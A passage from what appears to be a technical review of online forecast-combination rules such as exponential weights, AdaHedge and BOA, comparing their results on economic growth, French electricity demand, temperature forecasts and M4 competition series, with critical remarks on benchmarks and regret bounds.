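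Fixed share lowered the total loss by another 104. Instead of choosing one fraction of weight to share, Sancetta ran several side by side and weighted them with a second layer of exponential weights. In *variable share*, the amount of weight a forecaster gives up depends on its latest performance. In both versions, the second layer put more than 96% of its weight on 0.857, the largest fraction in the table of results. By the paper's own formula, a fraction of 0.857 moves most of the weight every day, and only 13% of any departure from equal weights survives the update. This conflicts with Sancetta's interpretation that the result favours infrequent changes of forecaster.

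The final weights at that setting were all between 1.3% and 1.6%, and equal weights would have been 1.5%. The rule that beat the best single forecaster was therefore very close to a plain average of the 66 distributions. Sancetta didn't report the plain average's score, so we can't tell whether the small differences in weight improved the score.

At least 57% of fixed share's gain came from a single day. The best single forecaster lost 86.86 on its worst day, while fixed share never lost more than 27.29 in a day. Sancetta traces the improvement to the crash of October 1987; until then, the two rules had performed almost equally well. A mixture with nearly equal weights limits the loss on such a day. If even one of the 66 distributions is wide enough, the mixture's loss exceeds that forecaster's by only about 4.2, whereas ordinary exponential weights may by then have reduced that forecaster's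 weight to almost zero. As in the third COVID-19 wave, keeping the forecasters' disagreement in the combined distribution helped when the outcomes were surprising.

### Large pools of uneven quality

Learned weights did far better in Ballarin and colleagues' test on quarterly US economic growth. The test combines forecasts from *echo state networks*, neural networks whose internal connections are random and stay fixed. Only the final layer, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, is fitted to data. The inputs are 33 monthly and daily economic and financial series. Each random draw gives a different network, so large pools are easy to create, and each pool in the test has 1,000 networks.

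Ballarin and colleagues built 16 pools from four network designs. In the simplest pools, the 1,000 networks differ only in their random connections. In others, they also varied the networks' *leak rate*, which controls how quickly the memory of past inputs fades, or the size of the regression penalty, or both. They fitted every network once, on data from before the test, and left it unchanged for the 48 quarters of forecasts. The combination rules therefore differ only in their weights, which avoids the main problem of the epidemic study.

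The next table gives squared error as a fraction of the squared error from always forecasting the average growth rate before the test. Each figure is an average over the four network designs.

| What varies within the pool | Equal weights | Inverse squared error, rolling window | Hedge, constant rate | Hedge, decreasing rate | Follow the leader | AdaHedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections only | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
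| Leak rate too | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Penalty too | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Leak rate and penalty too | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

AdaHedge, which adjusts its learning rate according to past losses, beat equal weights in all 16 pools and cut the squared error by 28% on average. Follow the leader beat equal weights in 14 pools. These gains are much larger than any in the epidemic study. However, all 16 pools forecast the same 48 quarters, so a few unusual quarters could have favoured the same rules in every pool.

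The pools explain much of the difference. A simple autoregression, which predicts growth from the previous quarter's growth, has a relative error of 0.758, and the plain average did worse in 12 of the 16 pools. In the pools where the penalty varies, about a fifth of the networks have such a heavy penalty that their forecasts are close to zero. Nobody had screened out the weak models, whereas surveys of professional forecasters and small pools of established methods have usually been screened. Ballarin and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Graham Elliott and J. Liao, who found that optimal weights gain mainly by discarding some forecasts and averaging the rest. A trimmed average, which drops the worst half of the pool and weights the others equally, would have been an informative extra benchmark.

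The learning rate also mattered. In the simplest pools, Hedge with a constant or decreasing rate stayed fairly close to the plain average because the rate was low compared with the differences in total loss. AdaHedge chose higher rates. Squared errors in this test could fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so the standard formulas for the rate carried no guarantee and their values were effectively arbitrary. When Ballarin and colleagues repeated the test with errors capped and rescaled to that range, follow the leader and AdaHedge performed about as well as before.

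A few networks ended up with most of the weight. The best of the four designs did about equally well with follow the leader, which puts all the weight on the current leader, and AdaHedge, which can spread it. In the four kinds of pool, its relative errors were 0.59, 0.48, 0.47 and 0.47 with follow the leader, and 0.59, 0.53, 0.49 and 0.48 with AdaHedge. The choice of rule mattered more for weaker designs. In one pool with varying penalties, follow the leader had a relative error of 0.91, worse than the plain average's 0.74, while AdaHedge had 0.59.

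Ballarin and colleagues place follow the leader's error "in or below the extreme left tail" of the individual networks' errors, which is puzzling because follow the leader can hardly beat the best network on the same losses. In each quarter, the rule incurs the loss of the network that was leading, and the lowest total in the pool rises by no more than that loss. Over all quarters, the rule's total must therefore be at least as large as the best network's, apart from a negligible effect of the first quarter, when the rule averages all 1,000 networks. An error lower than every network's would mean that the ranking used losses from before the test, or losses that weren't yet known.

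The rolling window's poor result is weak evidence about look-back windows. Hedge, AdaHedge and follow the leader used the full record since the start of the test. The rolling rule used only recent quarters, but its weights also responded much less to differences in error. A network with half the typical squared error gets only about twice the typical weight, or 0.2% in a pool of 1,000, so the rule would have stayed close to the plain average with any window. A proper test would have used exponential weights with several values of $W$.

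Miao and Polak (2023) combined a similarly varied pool in an earlier finance study, *Online Ensemble of Models for Optimal Predictive Performance*. They forecast monthly returns for 60 sectors of the US stock market with 16 models: three linear regressions, a set of boosted decision trees, and neural networks with one to twelve layers. The inputs summarised 94 characteristics of about 9,000 companies. Some models were consistently poor in one sector and good in another, so Miao and Polak learned separate weights for each sector. They used multiplicative updates with a learning rate of at most ½ and a gain based on out-of-sample $R^2$, which is one minus the ratio of the squared forecast errors to the squared returns. Because the returns in a sector are the same for every model, ranking models by $R^2$ gives the same order as ranking by squared error.

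Miao and Polak fit the models on a rolling window of inputs, but the weights have no cut-off. Each update uses only the latest result, and its effect stays in the weights from then on. Miao and Polak report that the learned weights did better than both the individual models and their plain average, and that a strategy of moving money between sectors beat the market even after cautious allowances for trading costs. The comparison with the plain average is the relevant one for the weights, because the trading profits also depend on the models, the inputs and the rule for choosing sectors.

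### Regret bounds when the best model never changes

Ballarin and colleagues also proved regret bounds that don't grow with the length of the series. The bounds require losses between 0 and 1 whose expected values stay the same over time, and a single best forecaster. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between its expected loss and the runner-up's. If losses are independent from one round to the next and there are no ties for the lead, the expected regret of follow the leader is at most

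$$2+\frac{2\ln N+4}{\Delta^2}.$$

The wrong forecaster leads after $t$ rounds only if random variation has offset an expected deficit of at least $t\Delta$. The probability of this falls exponentially with $t$, so the expected number of rounds with the wrong leader is finite. A similar argument, adapted from earlier work by Jaouad Mourtada and Stéphane Gaïffas, gives a bound of $(5\ln N+25)/\Delta$ for Hedge with the decreasing rate $\eta_t=2\sqrt{\ln N/t}$.

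The new results extend such bounds to losses that depend on the past, as those of successive quarters do. They measure dependence with coefficients $\varphi_n$. Each is the most that knowing everything up to now can change the probability of an event $n$ or more rounds ahead. As long as these coefficients add up to a finite number, follow the leader's expected regret is at most

$$3+\frac{8\left(1+4\sum_n\varphi_n\right)(\ln N+4)}{\Delta^2}.$$

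If $\varphi_n$ starts at one half and halves each round, the sum is 1. For 1,000 forecasters and a gap of 0.1, the bound is then about 43,600, compared with about 1,780 for independent losses. The decreasing version of Hedge has a similar but longer bound under slightly stronger conditions.

These figures are no use for 48 quarters, because regret over that period can't exceed 48. Even if the losses are independent, the bound for follow the leader is below 48 only when the gap between the best and second-best models is more than 0.62. The bound for Hedge is above 48 whatever the gap. Hedge's ordinary worst-case bound, $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, is 18.2 and needs no assumptions about the gap or the dependence in the losses. With 1,000 networks that differ only in their random connections, the gap is probably tiny, which makes the new bounds even larger. Ballarin and colleagues recognise this and suggest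 treating similar models as a group.

In their simulations, the actual regret was well below the bounds and hardly changed when they made the losses more dependent. Other simulations support the explanation based on the pool. Learned weights had a much larger advantage over simple combinations when the pool contained the best possible predictor and the other forecasters used few of the relevant variables. The differences were generally smaller without that predictor. This matches Qian and colleagues' distinction between finding one good forecaster and improving on all of them.

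The theorems can't help with the choice of a look-back window, because they assume that the best forecaster never changes.

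## Long records: electricity and weather

Electricity demand and temperature suit regret-minimising weights better than epidemic waves do. The records run for years, several good models already exist, and the models' relative skill changes with the season and the time of day. For six forecasters and losses between 0 and 1, exponential weights have a regret bound of 0.30 a day over ten days, but only 0.03 a day over the 912 days of a recent French test on electricity demand.

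Even these long records provide fewer rounds for learning the weights than their length suggests. The French test has 43,776 half-hourly values, but each half-hour of the day has its own weights, which are learned from only 912 rounds.

### Models for winter, weekends and holidays

The French electricity company EDF tried these methods early. Electricity is hard to store, so production must match demand at every moment. As Gaillard (2015) explains in *Contributions à l'agrégation séquentielle robuste d'experts*, a thesis written partly at EDF, market competition and new uses of electricity had made the company doubt that demand would follow its old patterns. EDF therefore wanted methods that react to change.

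*Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues, 2012) combines day-ahead forecasts of hourly demand in Slovakia and half-hourly demand in France. Each forecaster may cover only certain periods, such as winter or working days. Researchers call such forecasters *specialised* or *sleeping experts*, an idea that dates from 1997.

Total losses no longer give a fair comparison, because a summer model that is absent for half the year collects only about half the losses. Devaine and colleagues therefore count regret against forecaster $j$ only over the rounds in which $j$ is awake:

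$$R_{j,T}=\sum_{t\,:\,j\ \text{awake}}\big(\ell(\hat y_t,y_t)-\ell_{j,t}\big).$$

Exponential weighting can still be used when some forecasters are asleep, if every awake forecaster gets a weight proportional to $e^{\eta R_{j,t-1}}$. When all forecasters are always awake, the combination's own loss cancels and this formula gives the ordinary exponential weights.

Devaine and colleagues also simplified an older *specialist* rule. It keeps the weights of sleeping forecasters unchanged, applies the usual exponential factors to the awake ones, and rescales the awake group so that its total weight stays the same. Suppose A, B and C each have a third of the weight, C is asleep, A has a loss of 0.2 and B has a loss of 0.8. With $\eta=1$, A's weight rises to 0.43, B's falls to 0.24 and C's stays at 0.33.

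For losses between 0 and 1, the regret of this rule against any forecaster is at most $\ln N/\eta+\eta T/8$. The bound depends on all $T$ rounds, even for a forecaster that is awake in few of them. With ten forecasters and a year of daily forecasts, it is 20.5 at the best rate. That is too loose to be useful for a holiday model that is awake on 11 days, because regret over 11 days cannot exceed 11. A variant with a separate rate for each forecaster has a bound that depends on the number of rounds awake, but Devaine and colleagues found that it performed no better in practice.

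Their version of fixed share takes all the weight from a forecaster that goes to sleep and divides it equally among those awake in the next round. When the forecaster wakes, it gets a new share that doesn't depend on its own record. A winter model therefore loses the benefit of its good record every spring, whereas the specialist rule preserves it until the autumn.

The rules reduced the mean squared error on both data sets. On the French data, the combinations also made large errors less often than the individual models did.

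### Learning rates and the opera package

Devaine and colleagues first tested each rule with the best parameters in hindsight, then with parameters chosen as the data arrived. Pfitzner and colleagues describe the second procedure for exponential weights. Several copies run with different learning rates, and each round uses the copy with the lowest total loss so far. This applies follow the leader to the learning rates and has no regret guarantee, which a second layer of exponential weights over the copies would have provided.

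The later rules ML-Poly and BOA made this search largely unnecessary because they calculate their rates from past losses. For ordinary exponential weights, Pfitzner and colleagues also got better results with an adaptive rate than with a set of competing copies.

During his doctorate, Gaillard implemented these methods in the R package *opera* ("Online Prediction by ExpeRts Aggregation"). The temperature studies and the recent French load study below use it. His thesis also has a chapter on how to design the pool of forecasters, since a combining rule can only make use of differences that already exist between their forecasts.

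Later work applies the method to small areas rather than national demand. *Frugal day-ahead forecasting of multiple local electricity loads by aggregating adaptive models* (2023) covers about 2,200 substations in France. It uses aggregation to transfer forecasting models from one series to another.

### Eleven temperature forecasts in France

Pfitzner and colleagues tested four rules at 33 French weather stations from March 2020 to September 2023. For most horizons, the pool has 11 forecasts:

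- the raw output of three weather models;
- the same three forecasts after a statistical correction with random forests;
- the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% quantiles of a corrected ensemble, which is a set of runs of one weather model.

The outer quantiles are deliberately too cold or too warm. A convex combination can't leave the range of its pool, and without these quantiles the observed temperature often fell outside that range. With 18 horizons, from 6 to 84 hours, there are 594 pairs of station and horizon, each with its own weights and up to 1,253 daily rounds. The next table gives the root mean squared error in degrees Celsius over all pairs.

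| Rule | Ordinary version | Gradient version |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights, adaptive rate | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| BOA | 1.26 | 1.24 |
| ML-Prod | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| ML-Poly | 1.38 | 1.24 |

The error was 1.41 for equal weights, 1.37 for the best single forecaster in hindsight and 1.23 for the best fixed combination in hindsight. The gradient version of BOA had an error 12% lower than equal weights, and the difference was statistically significant for 99.7% of the pairs after correction for multiple testing. This is much stronger evidence for learned weights than the epidemic study provides.

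The makeup of the pool helps to explain the gain. Equal weights give every model the same influence, but one raw model had an error of 2.27 degrees, against 1.42 for the best corrected model whose score the study reports. A plain average of only the corrected forecasts would have been a harder benchmark. Even so, equal weights, which require no learning, did significantly better than the best single forecaster for 47.5% of the pairs and significantly worse for 13.5%.

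That helps to explain the large effect of the gradient version, which aims at the best mixture instead of the best single forecaster. It improved all four rules, and ML-Poly went from doing worse than the best single forecaster to tying for first place.

The main operational rival was the National Blend of Models, used by the US National Weather Service. The blend first subtracts a running average of each model's recent errors from its forecast, then weights the corrected forecasts in inverse proportion to their discounted losses. Pfitzner and colleagues used squared error for the losses, which makes the weighting one of the schemes that Bates and Granger proposed in 1969. The discount factor is 0.975 from September to May, which gives a memory of about 40 days, and 0.95 in summer, which gives about 20 days.

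The blend had an error of 1.31 degrees, and BOA did significantly better for 93.3% of the pairs. But the two methods differ in their forecasts as well as their weights, because the blend corrects the forecasts for bias. This correction makes the forecasts more alike, and the blend's weights stay close to equal. Giving BOA the same corrected forecasts would have isolated the effect of the weights.

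### A direct test of the look-back window

Pfitzner and colleagues then varied the look-back window while keeping the same 11 forecasts, which isolated the window's effect in a way the epidemic study did not. As the window grew from its minimum of 60 days, the error generally fell for all four rules. It dropped sharply at about 360 days, rose slightly around 300 and 600 days, and fell more slowly after that.

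Their explanation is that the most useful losses come from the same time of year, and a window of about 360 days includes them. A somewhat shorter window, or one of about 600 days, adds losses from other seasons instead. Even the 60-day window gave a lower error than equal weights or the best single forecaster in hindsight.

The evidence for a yearly cycle is limited because the record covers less than three and a half years. The test itself also causes part of the flattening beyond 600 days, since a 600-day window and the full history give identical weights until day 600 and can differ only on the last 653 days.

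The learning rate also changed with the window. BOA lowers its rate as squared differences in loss add up, so the rate stays higher in a shorter window. As with the worst-case rate, chance then moves the weights about as much in a short window as in a long one. A lower rate might have made short windows more competitive.

Météo-France, the French weather service, has nevertheless used BOA with a 60-day window in its daily operations for several years. A short window helps when the service upgrades a weather model, because the old version's errors soon stop affecting the weights. It also makes the weights more responsive to brief changes in skill, but somewhat reduces average accuracy.

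But a window long enough to do well on average can still adapt far too slowly to a particular event. In December 2021, nearly all the forecasts for Chamonix, in the Alps, were too warm for about ten days, and only the 10% and 30% quantiles stayed close to the observed temperatures. With a 500-day window, none of the rules gave those two quantiles much weight.

### Waking a forecaster before it is needed

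The calendar tells a load forecaster when to use a holiday model, but it doesn't tell anyone when the weather models will miss a cold spell. In the second part of their study, Pfitzner and colleagues tried to predict this. For each station and horizon, they used the following daily procedure:

1. Train boosted regression trees on all earlier days to predict the error that BOA would make without the 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% quantiles.
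2. If the predicted error is at least 0.5 degrees too warm, wake the 10% and 30% quantiles. If it is at least 0.5 degrees too cold, wake the 70% and 90% quantiles. Otherwise leave all four asleep.
3. Combine the awake forecasters with BOA. The raw models, the corrected models and the median are always awake.
4. Treat each sleeping forecaster as if it had issued the combined forecast, so that it neither gains nor loses ground.

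Boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones. The trees need some history, so the combination leaves out the four quantile forecasts for the first 99 days.

| Measure, in degrees Celsius | BOA | BOA with sleeping forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error, all pairs | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| Absolute error exceeded 5% of the time, all pairs | 2.53 | 2.46 |
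| Root mean squared error, Chamonix at 48 hours | 1.68 | 1.54 |
| Absolute error exceeded 5% of the time, Chamonix at 48 hours | 3.53 | 3.06 |

The average gain was about 2% and was significant for 36.4% of the pairs. The sleeping version did significantly better than the best fixed combination in hindsight for 31.3% of the pairs and significantly worse for 23.1%. In the Chamonix cold spell, the trees activated the two cold quantiles, and the combined forecast moved towards the observations.

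Not all of this gain comes from letting forecasters sleep. The trees also use information that BOA does not, such as how much the models disagree and how far their earliest forecasts were from the temperature just observed. A further test could subtract the predicted error from BOA's forecast and leave the pool unchanged. Pfitzner and colleagues chose the 0.5-degree threshold on data from September 2023 to February 2025, after the test period. This keeps the test data separate, but a user in 2020 could not have chosen the threshold this way.

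Fixed share added noise compared with all the rules in the first part, even though it seems suited to cases where the best forecaster changes. The biased quantiles are often useful for only one or a few days at a time, so weights based on past losses may shift too late, whereas the trees can react before the first bad forecast.

Better prediction of the errors could still help, since the error would have fallen to 1.08 degrees if the trees had always identified the right group to wake. A second calculation, which assumed no loss whenever the trees woke a biased quantile, gave 0.89. Pfitzner and colleagues conclude that better specialised forecasters offer the larger improvement. But assuming zero loss is far more generous than assuming the trees always pick the right group, so we can't tell from these two figures which improvement would matter more.

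### Six input windows for French electricity demand

Drobac, Brégère and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Time Series Dynamics with Sliding-Window Signatures for Online Forecasting*, used BOA to combine models that look back over different lengths of input. They forecast French national electricity demand two days ahead for every half-hour from January 2024 to June 2026, after fitting their models to data from 2018 to 2023. Their method, *SigAdapt*, works like this:

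1. Take input windows of 2, 7, 14, 28, 84 and 168 days. For each, calculate a *signature*, a list of numbers that describes how demand and temperature moved within the window.
2. For each half-hour of the day, fit a linear regression of demand on the signature and the calendar, with a penalty on large coefficients.
3. Let some of the coefficients drift over time with a Kalman filter, which updates them after each forecast error.
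4. Combine the six forecasts for each half-hour with BOA.

The numbers in a signature are integrals along the path of the data. One of them is $\int s\,dx_s$, which multiplies each change in temperature $x$ by the time $s$ at which it happened. For a 10-degree drop, this integral is −10 if the drop happens on day 1 of a week and −70 if it happens on day 7. The final temperature is the same in both cases, but buildings that have been cold for a week need more heating. A linear regression on enough such integrals can approximate any continuous function of the path, so a simple model can capture complicated effects of recent weather.

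SigAdapt had a root mean squared error of 1,168 megawatts (MW) and an average percentage error of 1.66%. The next table separates the effect of combining windows from the effect of the models. Errors are in megawatts, and the best window is the one chosen in hindsight for having the lowest error over the whole test.

| Models in the pool | Best single window | Six windows combined | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
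| Signatures, coefficients drift | 1,288 | 1,168 | −9.3% |
| Signatures, coefficients fixed | 1,566 | 1,260 | −19.5% |
| Linear models without signatures, coefficients drift | 1,606 | 1,607 | +0.1% |

Allowing a different best window for each half-hour lowers the first benchmark to 1,257 MW, and the combination is still 7.1% better. No rule that fixes its window in advance could have matched the combination.

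The combination can beat every window because errors partly cancel, and how much they cancel depends on their correlation. Suppose $K$ forecasters have the same error variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$. The variance of their plain average is then

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

The errors of the six signature models had an average correlation of 0.61. If the errors had equal variances, averaging the six forecasts would reduce the root mean squared error by 18%. The six linear models differed only in which past temperature they used, from 2 to 168 days before the target time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.99, so averaging would reduce the error by only 0.4% under the same assumption. In the test, combining the six linear models gave an error of 1,607 MW, compared with 1,606 MW for the best of them and 1,625 MW for a linear model with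 no past temperature.

This calculation involves no learning, and Drobac and colleagues don't report the plain average of the six signature models, so we can't tell how much of the 9.3% comes from BOA's weights. The windows were probably not equally good, so equal weights would have gained less than 18%, but averaging alone might still account for much of the improvement.

The result also doesn't show how far back the *weights* should look. All six lengths are input windows, which change only how much history each model takes as input, since every model was fitted to the same six years. BOA had no cut-off for past losses, and the newest losses it used were two days old, to match the forecast horizon.

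Combining six models with fixed coefficients gave an error of 1,260 MW, almost the same as letting the coefficients of each half-hour's best model drift. A varied set of windows can therefore replace drifting coefficients. Doing both was better than either alone, but the gains overlapped because both methods respond to changes in demand.

### Where SigAdapt lost

The closest model to SigAdapt in accuracy on French demand was TiDE, a neural network with an average error of 1,205 MW over five training runs. SigAdapt had a lower error than all five runs, but the difference was not statistically significant. TiDE did better than SigAdapt mainly in August and December, when holidays disrupt normal demand. An additive model with hand-made temperature features had an error of 1,504 MW, or 1,280 MW when a Kalman filter updated it. The pretrained model Chronos-2, which was not trained on this series,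 had an error of 1,774 MW.

All the models received the observed temperature for the day they were forecasting. A real user would have only a weather forecast, and its errors would affect the forecasts from all six windows. This would probably raise the correlation between those forecasts' errors and reduce the gain from combining them.

Drobac and colleagues also tested SigAdapt on public data. It had or tied for the lowest error on 17 of 20 demand series from three energy forecasting competitions. On demand in six European countries, it had the lowest error only in Hungary. Its average error across the six countries, in standardised units, was 0.417, compared with 0.403 for both TiDE and Chronos-2.

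The difference tracks how much temperature helps predict demand. SigAdapt was best or tied for best on every demand series where current temperature explained at least 10% of the variation in demand beyond what the calendar explained. It lost only on series below that level. In one competition zone where SigAdapt lost to Chronos-2, temperature explained only 1% of the variation in daily demand, compared with 71% in another zone where it won. In the first zone, most of the signature adds noise.

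Electricity prices were also difficult. SigAdapt's average error across five markets was 0.399, against 0.393 for Chronos-2, and its worst errors came around price spikes. A spike affects a signature for as long as it stays in the input window. It leaves short windows first, so the combination gives partial protection. A linear model still follows sudden jumps poorly.

### Forecasting the whole distribution

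Grid operators and weather services often need the probability of an extreme outcome as well as a central forecast. The Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014 required probability forecasts, and Gaillard and his colleagues won its electricity demand and price tracks. These wins are only indirect evidence for combining, because their demand forecasts came from additive models fitted to quantiles, while their price work also included a combination of individual predictors.

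A standard loss for distribution forecasts is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $z$, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{z\ge y\}\big)^2\,dz,$$

where the indicator is 1 if $z\ge y$ and 0 otherwise. The score is in the units of the forecast, lower is better, and for a single-valued forecast it equals the absolute error.

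Mixing distributions brings a benefit much like the one from averaging forecasts under squared error. For weights $w_i$, the score of the mixture is

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{CRPS}(F_i,y)-\frac12\sum_{i,j}w_iw_j\int\big(F_i(z)-F_j(z)\big)^2dz.$$

Suppose one forecaster is certain of 20 degrees and another of 24. If the outcome falls between them, a half-and-half mixture has a loss of 1, half the forecasters' average loss of 2. A midpoint forecast of 22 degrees would have a loss of 0 if the outcome were 22, but 2 if it were 20 or 24.

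In *AdaWeather*, Dhanuka, Singh and colleagues (2026) designed a rule called VT-MOS that competes with the best fixed mixture for this loss. It starts with many random sets of weights (1,000 in their main setting) and keeps a running total of each mixture's CRPS, with no look-back window. Mixtures with lower totals get exponentially more influence on the combined distribution.

They tested it on temperature forecasts for India in 2024 and 2025, on a grid with points about 28 kilometres apart and at horizons of 12 to 72 hours. The pool had five ensemble systems: the machine-learning models FCN3, FGN and GenCast, the European system IFS and the Canadian system GEM. They also trained a neural network on data from 2019 to 2022 to choose weights for each place, and in one version they added its output to the pool as a sixth forecaster. The table gives the mean CRPS in kelvins.

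| Method | Mean CRPS |
|---|---|
| VT-MOS with the neural network in the pool | 0.503 |
| VT-MOS with the five systems | 0.515 |
| Exponential weights on the five systems | 0.537 |
| Neural network alone | 0.541 |
| Best single system, FCN3 | 0.583 |
| Equal weights | 0.699 |

VT-MOS lowered the loss by 12% relative to the best single system and by 26% relative to equal weights. Adding the neural network lowered it by a further 2%. Learning the weights from recent losses thus did slightly better than learning them from four earlier years, and the two complemented each other.

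Equal weights were easy to beat here as well, because FCN3 and GEM had mean losses of 0.583 and 0.615 while the other three systems had losses of 1.0 to 1.2. Those three systems' losses hardly grew, or even fell, between 12 and 72 hours ahead. Errors in the weather forecast itself usually grow with the horizon, so much of their loss may be a constant bias, perhaps from differences in grids or terrain. A simple correction might have removed much of this bias and made equal weights more competitive. A plain average of FCN3 and GEM would also have been a more demanding benchmark.

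In each of ten Indian cities, VT-MOS beat equal weights and FCN3, but ordinary exponential weights did worse than those two. In Delhi, the loss for exponential weights was 1.055, against 0.885 for equal weights and 0.644 for FCN3. Exponential weights should not stay that far behind a consistently better forecaster for two years. Dhanuka and colleagues don't explain the conflict with the national result, so the advantage of VT-MOS over exponential weights is less certain than its advantage over FCN3.

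The regret bound for VT-MOS against the best fixed mixture is

$$\frac{(b-a)(N-1)}{2}\ln T+C,$$

where $b-a$ is the range of possible temperatures and $C$ doesn't depend on $T$. With five forecasters, a range of 60 kelvins and 731 daily forecasts, the first term alone is 791, or 1.08 a day. That is more than the entire average loss of equal weights. By contrast, Vovk's aggregating algorithm guarantees a regret of at most $\frac{b-a}{2}\ln N$ against the best *single* forecaster, which is 48 in this example, or 0.07 a day.

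The theory and the experiment also differ in their learning rates. The theorem requires a rate of $2/(b-a)$, which is 0.033 when temperatures span 60 kelvins, but the published algorithm multiplies past losses by 2. The two agree only if the user first rescales temperatures to a range of 1. With losses in kelvins, the weights would react sixty times as strongly as the theorem allows. That might work well when the forecasts differ so much in skill, but the regret bound would no longer apply.

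## Tests across many series and with pretrained forecasting models

The electricity and weather studies used long records, but of only a few kinds of series. *Generalized Gibbs Ensemble Weighting for Forecast Combination* (Nuthanakaluva and Gaddam, 2026) compares combination rules on tens of thousands of short economic and business series, and on hourly and weekly data from several hundred sensors and electricity customers. Its rules are closely related to exponential weights ("Gibbs" is a name from physics for the same formula).

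The basic rule applies exponential weights to the squared errors after dividing each one by the largest in the pool for the same observation, which is necessary when the series have different units. Two other versions add $\lambda C_i$ to forecaster $i$'s loss, where $C_i$ depends on how its forecast $f_i$ differs from the plain average $\bar f$:

- The *directional* version uses $C_i=\bar f-f_i$, which favours high forecasts whatever the outcome.
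- The *symmetric* version uses $C_i=-(f_i-\bar f)^2$, which favours forecasts far from the average.

The symmetric version is closely related to the gradient version of exponential weights. The study defines the loss as half the squared error, so with $\lambda=\tfrac12$ the corrected loss is

$$\tfrac12(f_i-y)^2-\tfrac12(f_i-\bar f)^2=(\bar f-y)f_i+\tfrac12(y^2-\bar f^2).$$

The last term is the same for every forecaster, so it cancels out of the weights. The rest is half the gradient version's substitute loss, with the slope taken at the plain average instead of the combined forecast. The symmetric version's weights can therefore move towards a good mixture, not only towards the best single forecaster. This assumes the correction comes before the rescaling, as in the study's pseudocode but not its formulas, which reverse the order.

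### Forty-one systems from the M4 competition

The largest test uses forecasts that 41 systems submitted to the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 series. Nuthanakaluva and Gaddam sorted yearly, quarterly and monthly series separately by how much the 41 forecasts disagreed, which gave nine groups of 4,500 series. They compared the three Gibbs versions with seven simple rules: the mean, the median, a trimmed mean, inverse-loss weights, plain exponential weights, the best past forecaster and the average of the best three.

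| Series and disagreement | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly, high | Inverse loss | Median | Gibbs, basic |
| Yearly, medium | Gibbs, symmetric | Gibbs, basic | Inverse loss |
| Yearly, low | Average of best three | Inverse loss | Gibbs, basic |
| Quarterly, high | Median | Trimmed mean | Inverse loss |
| Quarterly, medium | Gibbs, symmetric | Gibbs, directional | Gibbs, basic |
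| Quarterly, low | Gibbs, directional | Gibbs, symmetric | Inverse loss |
| Monthly, high | Gibbs, symmetric | Average of best three | Gibbs, basic |
| Monthly, medium | Inverse loss | Plain exponential | Trimmed mean |
| Monthly, low | Gibbs, directional | Inverse loss | Gibbs, symmetric |

A Gibbs rule came first in five of the nine groups. But three of the ten rules compared were Gibbs rules, so they would take first place in at least five groups about 10% of the time even if all ten rules were equally good. The basic Gibbs rule, which uses only past losses, never came first. Inverse-loss weights, which date from 1969, reached the top three in seven groups, plain exponential weights in only one, and the plain average in none. The study reports only ranks for M4, so a first place could reflect a gain of 5% or of 0.01%.

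The poor result for plain exponential weights may be due to their learning rate. The study doesn't report the rate or whether these weights used rescaled losses. Without rescaling, no single rate could suit all the datasets. In the study's other tests, the mean squared error of the best rule was about 0.0007 for road traffic and 31,000 for electricity. A rate of 1 would leave the weights almost equal for traffic and put nearly all the weight on one forecaster for electricity.

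Each system forecast each M4 series only once, so the rules could learn only from errors on other series, which were processed in sequence. Each group has three blocks of 1,500 series. In each block, the first 500 serve as a warm-up and the other 1,000 count towards the result. For each new series, the Gibbs rules drew 200 of the series already processed and computed the weights from the systems' errors on those. "Past" here refers to the order of processing, so a "past" series may cover later dates than the one being forecast. The test can therefore show whether a system that is good on some series is also good on similar ones, but not how far back in time weights should look.

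### Five recent windows

The rolling tests follow each series through time. They use hourly road traffic from 100 sensors, hourly electricity use by 100 customers and 137 weekly series of solar power. The pools contain eight or nine simple forecasts, such as the last value, the value a week earlier and the average for that hour of the week. After a warm-up, the weights come from the last five forecast windows of the same series.

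| Data | Forecast window | Best Gibbs rule | Best simple rule | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 48 hours | Directional | Average of best three | 0.48% |
| Electricity | 24 hours | Basic | Inverse loss | 0.35% |
| Solar | 5 weeks | Basic | Average of best three | 1.80% |

These margins are small compared with the benefit of combining at all. On the traffic data, the best Gibbs rule had a squared error 5.4% lower than that of a rule that always used the best recent forecaster. The plain average of the best three achieved 92% of that improvement. Small margins on the electricity data are also fragile because the study sums raw squared errors, so a few large customers could decide the ranking.

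The largest margin, for solar power, may depend on information that a real user wouldn't have had. A new window starts each week, but each window runs for five weeks. When a new forecast is due, only the oldest of the last five windows is complete, and the newest has four weeks left. The study doesn't mention a delay to allow for these missing outcomes. If it used all five windows in full, every rule based on recent losses had an unfair advantage, and the more responsive rules may have gained the most.

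Five windows amount to ten days of traffic and five days of electricity use. Nuthanakaluva and Gaddam report no other window lengths, so the results don't show whether a longer record would have helped.

### Choosing the learning rate along the way

The Gibbs rules choose $\eta$ from 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 as the data arrive, and the two corrected versions also choose $\lambda$ from 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. These values of $\eta$ aren't directly comparable with learning rates elsewhere, because the program reaches its weights in 30 small steps. Each step changes a forecaster's log weight by about $\eta/N$ times its total loss. The result is ordinary exponential weights with a rate of about $30\eta/N$, apart from a cap on the steps and a tiny minimum weight. The highest setting, 0.2, amounts to a rate of 0.15 with 41 forecasters and 0.75 with eight.

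To choose a setting, the study uses a bandit rule called *Local-UCB*:

1. Issue the forecast with the current setting.
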